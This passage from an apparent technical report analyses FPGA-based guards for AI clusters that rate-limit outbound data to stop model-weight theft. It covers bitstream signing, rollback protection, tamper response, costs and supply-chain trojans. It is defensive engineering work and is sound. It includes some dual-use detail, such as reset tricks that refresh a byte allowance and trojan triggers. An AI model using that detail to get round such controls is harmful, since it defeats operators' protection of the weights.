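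A simple rate limiter could leak only the number of bytes that had passed, whereas a device that encrypts traffic or signs reports could leak valuable keys. One defence is masking, which splits each secret value into random pieces so that no single measurement reveals it. Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural-network circuits whose combined measure of chip area and delay was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of unmasked ones.

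If masking enlarged encryption circuits by a similar factor, it would be ruled out on the fastest links. The 800-gigabit design sketched earlier already filled about half of a large FPGA or more, so a version five times the size would not fit. Changing session keys frequently takes fewer resources than masking and leaves the attacker fewer measurements of each key. Shuffling the order of operations also takes fewer resources, but researchers have recovered the shuffled order from the same kinds of measurement.

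### Cloud FPGAs and their tenants

Much of the literature on FPGA security concerns clouds that rent FPGAs to customers. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (Ahmed, Mandebi et al., 2022) surveys the risks of letting several customers use one chip at once. A malicious customer could load a circuit that spies on the other customers, passes hidden messages, or overloads the chip until it fails or produces wrong results. Commercial providers avoid most of these risks by giving each FPGA to one customer at a time.

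Electronics For You's *When FPGAs Meet the Cloud*, a notice for a talk by an AMD engineer, warns that even when tenants take turns using an FPGA, the next tenant may be able to recover data left in the FPGA's internal memory or in the memory chips beside it. The data could include images, AI workloads and cryptographic keys.

These attacks matter much less for a guard with one owner and one fixed circuit. Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment* (2023) that remote spying through the chip's power supply relies on a circuit the attacker has uploaded. An intruder who can upload circuits to a guard has already defeated it. There is also no next tenant who could read what the owner left on the chip.

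The protection disappears if the operator puts other people's circuits on the same chip to save money. Leftover data can also matter when a board goes back to the manufacturer for repair, so staff should erase its keys and any flash memory before it leaves the building.

### What reprogramming can repair

An ASIC would have been immune to Thrangrycat's method because it has no bitstream to replace. However, ASIC owners could not have added a monitoring circuit in response to *Chypnosis* and would have had to wait for new chips. Mitard and colleagues successfully tested such a monitoring circuit on FPGAs, although AMD has not confirmed that it works.

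Not all of the flaws behind these attacks can be repaired on an installed chip. A new bitstream can correct a flaw in the owner's circuit, and a fuse can close the UltraScale bypass if the chip has the right one. Fixing Starbleed required new silicon, so a facility that had built its guards on the 7-Series would have had to buy replacements.

Many newer chips combine an FPGA with processors, whose firmware the manufacturer can update. AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware* (2025) describes a flaw in such firmware and a software remedy. Firmware flaws are easier to fix than flaws in silicon, but a plain FPGA has no such firmware. AMD's *Security is a Priority* also lists vulnerabilities in Vivado, the software that builds the bitstreams, so the engineers' computers need protection too.

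Reprogramming is easiest to justify for complicated devices. A gateway that rewrites packet headers will probably need corrections for years. A rate limiter that only counts bytes may never need a new circuit, so its owner could lock it after testing and lose little.

### Protecting the update process

The basic defence is to sign bitstreams and set each FPGA's fuses so that it loads only bitstreams that are both signed and encrypted. Each device should have its own encryption key. A shared key is simpler to manage, but an attacker who extracted it from one stolen device could decrypt the bitstreams of all the others.

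If version 4 of a filter's bitstream corrects a mistake in version 3, an intruder could still reinstall version 3, because its signature remains valid. Rollback protection prevents this by recording the lowest version that the device may accept, in memory that the intruder cannot rewrite. Any emergency copy stored on the board must also meet this minimum version. To undo a faulty update, staff would sign the older design again with a higher version number. Even with rollback protection, an approved file may be malicious, as Oesch and colleagues point out.

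Requiring several approvers reduces that risk. Suppose three people hold signing keys and any two can approve an update. If an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of obtaining each key, the attacker gets enough keys 0.7 percent of the time. Having only two key holders and requiring both to approve would lower this to 0.25 percent. But if each person also has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable, the two-person arrangement would block an urgent repair almost 10 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for two out of three.

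The UltraScale chips check a signature against a single public key, so multiple approvals have to be collected before the bitstream reaches the chip. A separate signing machine could require two approvals, or the key holders could combine partial signatures into one. Panoff and colleagues designed a related scheme for clouds. A small trusted component loads a bitstream only if both the customer and the provider are satisfied, and the provider can check for malicious circuitry without seeing the customer's design.

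An operator can also lock the configuration by disabling the debugging ports and adding a physical switch that blocks writing to the bitstream's memory. Staff then have to visit each device to update it. This is a minor nuisance for four devices at a cluster's edge, but with 100,000 devices, one on every accelerator, ten minutes each would add up to about eight person-years per update. A key held in fuses is even harder to change, because the owner can replace a stolen key only by replacing the chip.

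### Tamper response and false alarms

Many FPGAs can erase their keys when sensors detect unusual voltages or temperatures, but an attacker may trigger this erasure on purpose. Oesch and colleagues give the examples of a satellite and a heart monitor that shut down at a critical moment. In an AI cluster, an insider who could disturb the power supply might halt a training run or cut off a public service.

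False alarms would also become more frequent as devices were added. If each device had one every thousand years, four devices at the edge would produce one every 250 years, but 100,000 interlocks would produce about two a week. If the response permanently disabled an accelerator, as Petrie and Aarne consider for treaties, each false alarm would destroy expensive hardware. A company protecting its own weights would do better to close the link and send someone to investigate, since it can recover from an outage but not from a theft.

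The device cannot wait for a person before protecting its keys, because the *Chypnosis* attack succeeded against an alarm that was too slow. As a remedy, Mitard and colleagues tested an immediate reset, which clears the circuit's working data. If the long-term keys are stored safely elsewhere on the chip, the device can then reload its signed bitstream and resume within seconds.

A reset creates its own risk for a rate limiter, because it may clear the count of bytes sent. An intruder who could restart the device at will would get a new allowance each time, so with a daily limit of 1.08 gigabytes they could send out a terabyte after about 930 restarts. At five seconds per restart, roughly what Zhao and colleagues measured on their small board, that would take around 80 minutes on a fast link. The circuit should start with no credit after every reset, or keep its running total in memory that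 survives a reset. It should also have its own power supply, so that an intruder who controls a server's BMC cannot switch it off and on.

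## What an FPGA control layer would cost

The cost depends mainly on where the FPGAs go. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a gateway at the edge would probably cost a few million dollars, mostly for engineers' time, while a device beside every accelerator would cost a billion dollars or more, mostly for hardware.

| Up-front cost | Gateway at the edge | Device at every accelerator |
|---|---|---|
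| Number of devices | 4 to 64 | 100,000 |
| FPGA cards | $10,000 to $1.9 million | $950 million to $2.5 billion |
| Extra power and cooling equipment | Negligible | $75 million to $280 million |
| Circuit design and verification | $0.5 million to $12 million | $10 million to $100 million |
| Hostile testing | $0.8 million to $4 million | $0.8 million to $4 million |
| Total | $1.3 million to $18 million | $1.0 billion to $2.8 billion |
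| Share of the cluster's price | 0.02% to 0.2% | 13% to 35% |

These estimates combine list prices with assumptions about traffic and staffing, and the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The figures for individual accelerators assume network links of 400 gigabits per second.

### The price of the cluster

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs costs about $5.9 million. Computing hardware accounts for $3.4 million of this and physical infrastructure for the rest. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills 1,389 racks, so it would cost about $8.2 billion.

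Bernstein's figures work out to $35 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar $38 billion. NVIDIA's figure is $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thinks reflects future, more expensive GPUs. Prices are rising. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts the newer racks at up to $8.8 million each, or $12.2 billion for 1,389 of them. Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, describe a further round of increases in August. A control layer would account for a smaller share of a more expensive cluster's cost, so comparing it with $8.2 billion is conservative.

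### Devices at the edge

Four 100-gigabit links would carry the 320 gigabits per second of the public service described earlier, with little room left. Keeping each link no more than half full would take seven links, and a spare device for each would bring the total to 14 devices.

That traffic estimate assumes NVIDIA's older Hopper GPUs. If newer GPUs generated five times as many tokens, the same rules would require 64 devices. Sending multiple tokens per message would reduce that number.

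An FPGA placed inline on a cable needs two ports, one for each side, so an Alveo U45N, which has two 100-gigabit ports, can guard one 100-gigabit link. AMD's *Data Center Accelerator Cards* lists the U45N at $2,371, so four would cost about $9,500 and 14 about $33,000. AMD announced in its *Product Discontinuation Notice for Alveo and Other Accelerator Cards* (April 2026) that it was discontinuing some Alveo cards, so a buyer would need to check which are still on sale.

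The company might need a custom board instead of an off-the-shelf card, so that the servers can't access the power supply or configuration port. The top of the range allows about $30,000 per device for this, roughly the price of a high-end commercial FPGA card. Even at that price, 64 devices would cost less than one rack of GPUs.

For a treaty, storing the records would cost more than the FPGAs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the hard drives for a year of outgoing traffic in the wasteful streaming format would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. Storing only the text would cut this to about €240,000, as long as the operator could rebuild the exact original messages when an auditor asked. These figures cover one copy and exclude the servers that hold the drives.

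### A device for every accelerator

Current accelerators need much faster cards. Each GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 racks has 800 gigabits per second of network connectivity, and many earlier systems have 400 per GPU.

AMD lists its Alveo V80 card at $9,495. The card has four 200-gigabit ports, so it can receive 400 gigabits per second on two and send 400 on the other two. BittWare's IA-860m has three ports of up to 400 gigabits, enough to guard one 400-gigabit link. Arrow's *BittWare IA-860M-0001* lists it at $30,433 for one card and $24,605 each for orders of 5,000 or more. An 800-gigabit link would need two of either card.

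| Card | Cost for 100,000 links at 400 Gbit/s | Share of cluster price | Cost at 800 Gbit/s | Share of cluster price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Alveo V80 | $950 million | 12% | $1.9 billion | 23% |
| BittWare IA-860m | $2.5 billion | 30% | $4.9 billion | 60% |

A large customer might negotiate a lower price, but the price could also be higher. The reseller CDW-G's *AMD Alveo V80* page lists the card at $10,948, about 15 percent above AMD's list price. The V80 is useful mainly as a price guide, because AMD has discontinued its chip family and TechRadar's *AMD abandons HBM for inferior LPDDR5x* gives 30 June 2026 as the deadline for final orders.

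Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept extra costs for flexHEG of 1 to 2 percent in typical scenarios, 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with high-level support. For an $8.2 billion cluster, these shares come to about $820 to $1,640, $4,100 and $16,400 per accelerator. The V80 at 400 gigabits per second would be affordable only with high-level support, and the IA-860m would be too expensive even then. A cheaper board would help only to a limited extent, because Cankaya and colleagues price a mid-range FPGA chip at around $4,000, which is nearly all of the 5 percent share and doesn't include the rest of the board.

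The lighter role described earlier, in which FPGAs only control the keys and sample the data, would cost less. At one $2,371 card for every four GPUs, the cluster would need 25,000 cards, which would cost $59 million, or 0.7 percent of the cluster's price.

### Designing and verifying the circuit

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. Five engineers working for four months, at $300,000 a year each including overheads, would cost $500,000. A simple rate limiter might cost about that much, but a gateway that rewrites headers for millions of connections would need much more work before a company could rely on it.

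Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the Guarantee Processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, or $3 million to $12 million at $300,000 per person-year. They suggest that an outside project could produce a complete working version of flexHEG, including the enclosure and the software that checks the rules, for $10 million to $100 million.

Much of this money goes on verification, which means checking that a circuit does what its specification requires. Simulation cannot test every value of even a simple byte counter. A 64-bit counter has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a computer testing 100 million per second would take more than 5,800 years to try them all. Critical parts may therefore also need a formal proof.

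Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule. Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found that 87 percent of FPGA projects had let significant bugs reach production, and the 2026 survey found that this had become more common.

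Siemens sells verification software, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these problems. Many respondents also work on processors and AI accelerators, which are far more complicated than a rate limiter. But one reason the 2024 report gives for the bugs could also apply to a security device. Many FPGA teams want to start testing on real hardware quickly, so they do little checking first. A company building a guard would need to budget for more verification than a typical FPGA project gets.

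### Hostile testing

Cankaya and colleagues expect the staff who try to break into the gateway to be one of the main costs of a pilot, but they do not estimate the amount. If each specialist costs $400,000 a year, four working for six months would cost $800,000 and ten working for a year would cost $4 million.

The attacker considered in the SL5 draft could spend 250 times the cost of even the larger test. A test team's failure to break in would therefore be only weak evidence that a state could not, although the testers would have some advantages, such as full access to the design. The company would also have to repeat at least part of the test after every major change to the circuit.

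Hostile testing costs about the same whether a company installs ten devices or 100,000, because every device carries the same circuit. Its share of the total price is therefore large for an edge gateway and negligible for a control at every accelerator.

### Power, delay and downtime

Each V80 draws up to 190 watts, so 100,000 of them could draw 19 megawatts. Epoch AI uses an average industrial electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and adds 14 percent for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, running all the cards at full power would cost about $16 million a year.

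The equipment to power and cool the V80s would cost more. Bernstein's figures imply about $15 million of physical infrastructure per megawatt, or $280 million for 19 megawatts. If the cards drew only 50 watts each, this would fall to about $75 million. At a site that could not get more electricity, the company would have to install roughly 7,500 fewer GPUs to run the V80s at full power.

Delays also cost money because they leave accelerators idle. Epoch AI converts up-front costs into annual ones by multiplying the price of servers by 0.24 and the price of the building by 0.13. Applying these factors to the $8.2 billion cluster and adding operating costs gives about $1.8 billion a year, so each 1 percent of computing lost costs about $18 million a year.

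Suppose a training step takes ten seconds and includes 10,000 network exchanges that must happen one after another. If each exchange passes through two FPGAs that add half a microsecond each, the step takes ten milliseconds longer, a slowdown of 0.1 percent that would cost about $1.8 million a year. A slowdown of 6 percent, the worst that Wang and colleagues measured when their controller guarded a single busy GPU, would cost over $100 million. Without measurements from large training runs, the slowdown remains one of the most uncertain parts of the estimate.

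The gateway at the edge would hold packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds to hide their timing. A person reading an answer would hardly notice, because the model takes about 30 milliseconds to write each token. The delay could matter more for automated work. An AI agent that sent 1,000 messages through the gateway, waiting for a reply to each one, could lose up to 100 seconds.

A failed guard has to block its link. An hour with the whole cluster idle would cost about $200,000, plus any lost sales. Seven spare U45N cards cost about $17,000, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented five minutes of that downtime.

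A spare FPGA at every accelerator would double the control layer's hardware cost. Without spares, the nearly three FPGA failures a day estimated earlier would add to the roughly 48 daily interruptions expected, based on Meta's experience, in a cluster of this size. If each extra interruption stopped the whole cluster for five minutes, the loss would be about $17 million a year.

### Restrictions on staff

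Tightly capping outbound data and requiring two people to be present for sensitive work both take up employees' time. The amount of time is hard to predict because it depends on how well the company adapts its routines.

If 1,000 researchers, each costing $500,000 a year, lost 2 percent of their time waiting for approvals and slow transfers, the company would lose $10 million a year. At 5 percent, it would lose $25 million. If 50 technicians at $150,000 a year had to work in pairs, the company might need to hire another 50, at a cost of $7.5 million a year. Updating 100,000 FPGAs by hand would take eight person-years and cost more than $1 million each time.

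On these assumptions, restrictions on staff could cost more in two years than the whole edge gateway. Some of them would apply to any highly secure facility, so only part of this cost should be attributed to the FPGAs. But a company that chose its cap based on hardware prices alone would overlook what is probably the largest cost.

### When an ASIC becomes cheaper

An FPGA costs relatively little to start using because somebody else has already designed and manufactured the chip. An ASIC needs its own physical design and manufacturing run, but each finished chip is usually much cheaper. If developing the ASIC costs D dollars more than developing the FPGA version, and each finished device costs s dollars less, the ASIC becomes cheaper once the operator needs more than N devices:

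N = D / s

Petrie and Aarne's budget of $10 million to $100 million gives a rough range for D, although it is a research budget rather than a manufacturer's quote. If a finished ASIC board cost $2,000, it would save $7,495 compared with a V80, and the ASIC would break even at between about 1,300 and 13,000 devices. An edge gateway would need far fewer devices than this, while a control at every accelerator would need far more. At 100,000 devices, the ASIC would remain cheaper unless it cost about $750 million more to develop.

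ASICs also carry a greater risk of expensive mistakes. According to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of ASIC respondents reported success with their first manufactured version, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Most needed several attempts before production. Each extra attempt, if it cost $20 million, would raise the break-even point by about 2,700 devices, and the months of delay could matter more than the money.

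At the upper development budget, 100,000 ASIC boards would cost $300 million, or 3.7 percent of the cluster's price. That is within the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept under regulation. Designing a new ASIC and replacing every board once would bring the total to $600 million, well below the $950 million for V80s. The ability to reprogram an FPGA is therefore worth paying for at the edge, where it costs little, but it is a weak reason to buy 100,000 of them. These figures support Petrie and Aarne's plan to test ideas on FPGAs and then build the circuit into future network cards.

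### Whether AI has made circuits cheaper to design

Chip engineers now use AI widely, but there is little evidence of how much money it saves. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of respondents reported using AI or machine learning beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of bugs, write tests and measure how much of a design the tests cover. Only 9.0 percent said they had broadly integrated AI across their verification work. The survey counts older machine-learning methods as AI, so some of the 82.8 percent may not use current AI agents.

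The benefits respondents reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results. Verification still took up about half of project time, and most projects were still late. AI may have saved a lot of work on each task while designs became more complicated, but the survey cannot separate the two effects.

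Machine-written proofs could be especially useful for a small guard. A proof checker can confirm that each step follows, so the company doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. People would still have to decide what to prove. Siemens lists formal verification among the tasks that AI is beginning to change, but gives no cost figures for such proofs.

If verification made up half of design costs and AI halved the cost of verification, design costs would fall by a quarter. That would save $3 million on a $12 million gateway. The same saving on a control at every accelerator would be less than 1 percent of the price of the cards.

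## Supply-chain risks and how far they can be reduced

An operator can verify a circuit thoroughly and still install an unsafe device if someone has tampered with the chip, the board or the design software. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. It could switch off a rate cap, leak a key or shut the device down, and it usually does nothing until triggered.

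Testing is unlikely to activate a trojan with a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger for a trojan in a 100-gigabit port is a particular 64-bit sequence, random traffic at full speed would take about six years on average to produce it. A 128-bit sequence would take far longer than the age of the universe to appear by chance, but an attacker who knew the sequence could send it in a single packet.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

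The NSA defines three levels of assurance for chips in US military systems, based on how much an attack costs and how precisely the attacker can target it.

- Level 1 covers attacks that take up to about six person-years, use existing public technology and need one easy point of access, such as a network connected to the internet.
- Level 2 covers up to 50 person-years of work by a mixed team, which might subvert an air-gapped network or one person with a security clearance.
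- Level 3 covers national programmes that can recruit several people in different parts of the supply chain.

The SL5 draft's threat model includes 1,000 experts, who could do 50 person-years of work in less than three weeks, so a guard built to that standard belongs at level 3. Components connected to the guard may belong there too, because NSA warns against giving a networked component a lower level than anything it shares a trusted or unfiltered connection with. For a gateway, these components would include the machine that sets its rules.

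### Purchased circuits and design tools

Developers seldom write a whole FPGA design from scratch. They buy ready-made circuits, called IP blocks, for standard jobs such as running an Ethernet port. A dishonest employee at the seller, or an intruder on its network, could hide a trojan in one. Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* rates the design stage as particularly vulnerable because of these blocks and the software engineers use.

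At level 3, NSA recommends accepting only digitally signed blocks supplied as readable source code, and having two people with security clearances review them. Vendors often encrypt their blocks to protect their business, so this rule would exclude some convenient ones. Reviewers may miss a well-hidden trojan, but if someone finds it later, the operator can remove it by loading a new bitstream.

The vendor's design software could also add a trojan while turning the source code into a bitstream. An attacker might replace the operator's copy of the software with an altered one. To detect this, a separate team can obtain its own copy, install it on another computer and build the same design with the same settings. The two bitstreams should match, apart from details such as the time of the build.

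This comparison fails if the attacker altered the software at the vendor before release, because both copies would add the same trojan. The NSA considers it impractical for a single programme to examine the vendor's software for trojans. It recommends instead using a tool that tries to prove that the bitstream does exactly what the source code specifies.

The proof is difficult because vendors keep their bitstream formats secret and their tools rearrange the logic to make it smaller and faster. NSA suggests repeating the check after each stage of the build, so that each check covers fewer changes.

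Some smaller FPGAs avoid part of this problem. For example, volunteers have worked out the bitstream format of Lattice's ECP5 family and written open-source tools for it. An operator could use these tools to build the design or to examine the bitstreams that the vendor's tools produce. The ECP5 is far too slow for a 100-gigabit link, but it could enforce a one-megabit cap on a research enclave.

The operator's own engineers are another risk. At level 3, NSA assumes that at least one person with a clearance is working for the attacker. That person could add a trojan and weaken the tests that would reveal it, so NSA wants people other than the designers to review the circuit and the test plan.

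### What a foundry could change

A foundry is a factory that makes chips from other companies' designs. Its employees, or intruders on its network, could alter the finished layout or the masks that print it onto silicon. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of trojans mainly in early design and manufacturing. NSA notes that most foundries that make FPGAs are foreign-owned and outside the Pentagon's control, so it relies heavily on inspecting finished chips.

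The most thorough inspection is delayering, in which a laboratory strips the chip one layer at a time, photographs each layer and compares the pictures with the intended layout. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites a 2023 contest that tested this method on four generations of chips. One team made 40 small changes to the layouts, and another team found 37 of them. The three it missed were all on the newest chip, made on a 28-nanometre process. High-end FPGAs use processes of 7 to 16 nanometres, so finding changes on them is probably harder.

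If a laboratory can't examine every layer of an advanced chip, NSA allows it to work from the back and photograph only the transistors and the lowest wiring.

An attacker can also alter a chip without changing the shape of any of its parts. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon to control how each transistor conducts. An attacker who changes the dopants can leave a transistor permanently on or off while its outline and wiring look normal. Ordinary images of the chip may not reveal this, although more specialised microscope techniques sometimes can.

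Delayering destroys the chip, and NSA limits the full comparison to one chip. Checking one chip may be enough to find an altered mask, which would affect every chip it printed, but is unlikely to find a few altered chips mixed into a delivery. If one chip in a batch of 64 has a trojan, delayering one at random has a 1.6 percent chance of finding it, and delayering ten has a 16 percent chance.

The comparison also needs a trustworthy reference, which can be the FPGA vendor's layout, if the vendor supplies it, or another chip bought directly from the vendor. If the trojan is in the vendor's original design, the reference contains it too, so the comparison will not reveal it. NSA concludes that no practical amount of evaluation can guarantee that an FPGA family has no malicious function designed into it.

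### Packaging, boards and delivery

A packaging company encloses the bare chip, or die, and connects it to the pins. Someone there could add a second die that spies on signals, install a kill switch, or change a connection to disable a security feature. The NSA recommends visual inspection and three-dimensional X-rays. An X-ray would probably reveal an extra die more easily than a substitute die of the same size.

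The company that assembles the circuit board could fit a counterfeit FPGA, copy the keys or load a different bitstream. NSA recommends several precautions:

- The operator sends the bitstream separately to the assembler and to an independent team that checks the finished board.
- Staff load private keys only after assembly, in a secure building.
- The checkers compare the entire contents of the flash memory with the intended contents. Filling the unused space leaves nowhere to hide a second bitstream.
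- The checkers confirm that the device rejects files signed with the wrong key.

An operator who buys a ready-made FPGA card controls none of this work. NSA advises level 3 programmes to have their boards built under supervision, and to avoid any ready-made board whose loading process they cannot fully evaluate. Programmes should also check that the manufacturer has not already burned fuses in a way that weakens security. This is a strong argument for a custom board, even at the edge, where a standard card would be fast enough.

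A thief or spy could swap devices during delivery. NSA recommends numbered seals and carriers approved for secret goods, followed by an identity check on arrival. Many newer FPGAs contain a private key that nobody can read out. For the identity check, the chip signs a random number with this key, and the operator checks the signature against a public key from the vendor, not the distributor.

For older chips, the operator can load a temporary circuit that derives an identity from tiny differences between chips. Staff record this identity when they first inspect the chip and measure it again when the finished board comes back. Both methods reveal a substituted chip, but an altered chip from the genuine factory could still pass.

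The final step is loading the bitstream, which is where signatures, encryption and rollback protection apply.

### Whether an FPGA is safer than an ASIC

When a company orders an ASIC, the foundry receives the whole circuit. An engineer there who recognised the byte counter in a rate limiter could add a way around it. A foundry making FPGAs doesn't know whether a particular chip will end up in a radar, a telephone mast or an AI cluster. Even if it did, it would not know which parts of the chip would hold the counter.

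Petrie and Aarne rely on this uncertainty when they suggest an FPGA for the Guarantee Processor. Suppose a chip has a million lookup tables and a critical check uses seven of them, as the address filter described at the start does. If the seven tables' positions are random, an attacker who sabotages one table on the chip has a seven-in-a-million chance of hitting the check. Sabotaging 10,000 tables would raise the chance to about 7 percent, but would also risk breaking other customers' designs and drawing attention.

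The vendor's tools place related logic close together and near the pins it uses, so real layouts are not random. The operator could build several layouts and choose one at random for each device. Each layout would need its own timing checks and proof, so this is more practical for a small circuit than for one that fills the chip.

The argument doesn't apply to the parts of an FPGA that are the same on every chip, such as the configuration engine, the key storage, the transceivers and any built-in processors. A trojan in the configuration engine could make it accept an unsigned bitstream, however the operator's circuit is laid out. A trojan in a transceiver could hide data in the timing of the outgoing signal after the operator's circuit has re-timed the packets.

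The attacker also does not need to know the target when the foundry makes the chip. NSA points out that an attacker cannot single out one programme by changing an FPGA family's design, but can plant a weakness for later use. The attacker can then choose a target by triggering the trojan in that target's chips, while it stays dormant in everyone else's. NSA includes this threat at level 3, but not in its level 1 guide.

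An ASIC has some advantages. Its owner has the complete layout to use as the reference when a laboratory delayers the chip. If the guard is slow and simple, the owner could also choose an older manufacturing process. In the 2023 contest, the searchers found every change on the three older generations.

Official guidance is more complete for FPGAs than for ASICs. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists FPGA guides for all three levels, the last of which appeared in June 2023. The first ASIC guides came out on 25 August 2026 and cover only level 1. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the ASIC threat catalogue has 18 categories, while the level 3 FPGA guide has ten. An ASIC's owner has more of the design and manufacturing process to supervise, although these counts do not measure risk.

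FPGAs are therefore safer than ASICs in only some respects. An FPGA makes it much harder for a foundry to sabotage one owner's circuit, but the owner has to trust a large chip that somebody else designed and the closed software that generates the bitstream. For a handful of gateways, the FPGA is probably still the better choice, because a small ASIC order would be expensive and any mistake in the chip would be permanent.

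### Few makers and fewer foundries

Only three established companies outside China make FPGAs suitable for links of 100 gigabits per second or more. Two others make smaller chips that would suit a management network or a tightly capped enclave.

| Maker | Example family | Foundry | Likely use in a control layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, formerly Xilinx | Versal | TSMC, Taiwan | Fast links |
| Altera | Agilex 7 | Intel, United States | Fast links |
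| Achronix | Speedster7t | TSMC, Taiwan | Fast links |
| Lattice | Avant | TSMC, Taiwan | Slower links and board management |
| Microchip | PolarFire | UMC, Taiwan | Slower links and board management |

An operator who buys from both AMD and Achronix has two vendors but still depends on one foundry company, TSMC. Pairing AMD with Altera reduces that dependence if the operator chooses an Altera family that TSMC doesn't make, which rules out several of the older ones.

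Intel sold 51 percent of Altera to the investment firm Silver Lake in September 2025 and kept the rest. Altera still depends on Intel to manufacture its Agilex chips, so an operator has to consider the reliability of both companies. A change of owner can also alter which products a company keeps making and who can see its designs.

A distributor may have an FPGA card in stock, but a factory order for an advanced chip usually takes several months. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, some buyers waited more than a year for FPGAs. An operator who suddenly needs to replace every device cannot count on being able to buy the parts then.

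Trade rules matter most for a treaty. The United States requires a licence to export to China any FPGA whose transceivers can together carry at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction. Sixteen transceivers at 32 gigabits per second exceed that limit. A verification agreement with China would need either licences or slower chips, and China might prefer to use its own FPGAs anyway.

In January 2026 the United States also imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced computing chips, with exemptions for American data centres. A similar tariff on FPGAs would add less than $500,000 to the most expensive edge gateway priced earlier, but about $240 million to a layer of 100,000 AMD V80 cards.

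### Discontinued chips and shared flaws

AMD's decision to end the V80's chip family shows how quickly a design can lose its hardware. A bitstream for one FPGA family will not run on another. Engineers can reuse much of the source code, but they have to replace the vendor's blocks, check the timing again and repeat the hostile testing.

The usual precaution is to buy spares before production ends. This is cheap at the edge. If each of 14 devices fails once a century on average, the operator should expect one or two failures in ten years, and 14 spare U45N cards would cost about $33,000. A layer of 100,000 V80s with the same failure rate would need about 10,000 spares over the same period, costing $95 million.

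The NSA advises programmes to avoid chips near the end of production, because the vendor may not help with flaws that researchers find later. It also advises caution with new releases, because their flaws have not yet been documented. It still recommends modern families, since they include fixes for older problems. A reasonable compromise is a family that has been on sale for a few years and that the vendor has promised to support for many more.

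A stock of spares doesn't help if the chip's design has a flaw, because the spares have it too. After Starbleed, an operator with 7-Series chips in every gateway would have had to keep running devices with a known weakness or disconnect the cluster until replacements arrived. At the earlier estimate of $200,000 per idle hour, one week offline would cost about $34 million, more than the whole edge gateway.

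An operator can prepare by keeping a tested replacement built on another manufacturer's chip, though this means paying for a second design that may never be needed. The replacement is more useful if it is already running on the same cable.

### Layering the checks

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences from chip design through manufacture and finds that no single technique offers enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite the paper for three attacks: malicious IP blocks, trojans in the dopants and substitute dies inside the package. They say nobody can patch these after deployment. That is true of a finished ASIC, but an FPGA's owner can replace a malicious block in the bitstream.

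Ilhan and colleagues recommend layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips. They also propose neutral bodies that could verify manufacturing, and ways for companies to share data without revealing secrets. Layered checks suit guards at the edge well because there may be only a few dozen of them, so the operator can afford checks that would be far too expensive on 100,000 accelerators.

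The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues turns similar ideas into purchasing rules:

- **Custom development:** where the supply-chain risk of a critical component is unacceptable, the operator develops its own version and keeps the source code, build scripts and tests.
- **Different suppliers:** the operator avoids depending on one source where the market allows, and adds other safeguards where it does not.
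- **Inspection:** staff examine critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
- **Contracts:** suppliers pass the security requirements on to their own subcontractors.

An FPGA running the operator's own circuit only partly satisfies the custom-development rule, because the operator controls the source code but not the chip or, usually, the design software. The rule on suppliers has a similar gap, because two products with different brand names may contain the same FPGA. A buyer should ask which chip each one contains and which foundry made it.

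Thiergart and colleagues recommend lists of approved manufacturers to keep out counterfeits. They also mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source of some components, but private companies can use it only for government work.

The draft does not estimate what these measures would cost. If a laboratory charged $500,000 to delayer and compare one FPGA, the inspection could cost more than all the cards in a small edge gateway, but it would be less than 0.01 percent of the price of an $8.2 billion cluster. The inspection would be poor value for a company with a single rack of GPUs.

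### Two devices in series

The most useful protection against a compromised supplier is to use two suppliers, so that a trojan in one device is not enough to compromise the system. Thiergart and colleagues require each encrypted link between SL5 sites to have at least two encryptors in series from different manufacturers, following NSA's "Rule of Two".

The inner encryptor encrypts the readable data, and the outer one encrypts the result again, so an attacker needs to compromise both devices to read the traffic. A trojan in the outer device can leak only data that the inner one has already encrypted. A trojan in the inner device has access to the readable data, but the outer device encrypts anything the trojan hides in its output.

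The same arrangement works for rate limiters. If a trojan makes the inner device send too much, the outer one holds back the excess. A compromised outer device can send meaningless data at any speed, but it cannot send weights it has not received.

Putting two devices in series reduces availability, because a failure in either one closes the link. If each device were out of service 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year, the link would be closed for about 17 hours a year.

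### Three devices with a vote

Voting handles failures better. Three devices from different makers receive the same packet, and a final component, the voter, forwards it only if at least two approve. One broken device does not stop traffic, and one malicious device cannot approve a packet by itself. The interim flexHEG report suggested an arrangement like this.

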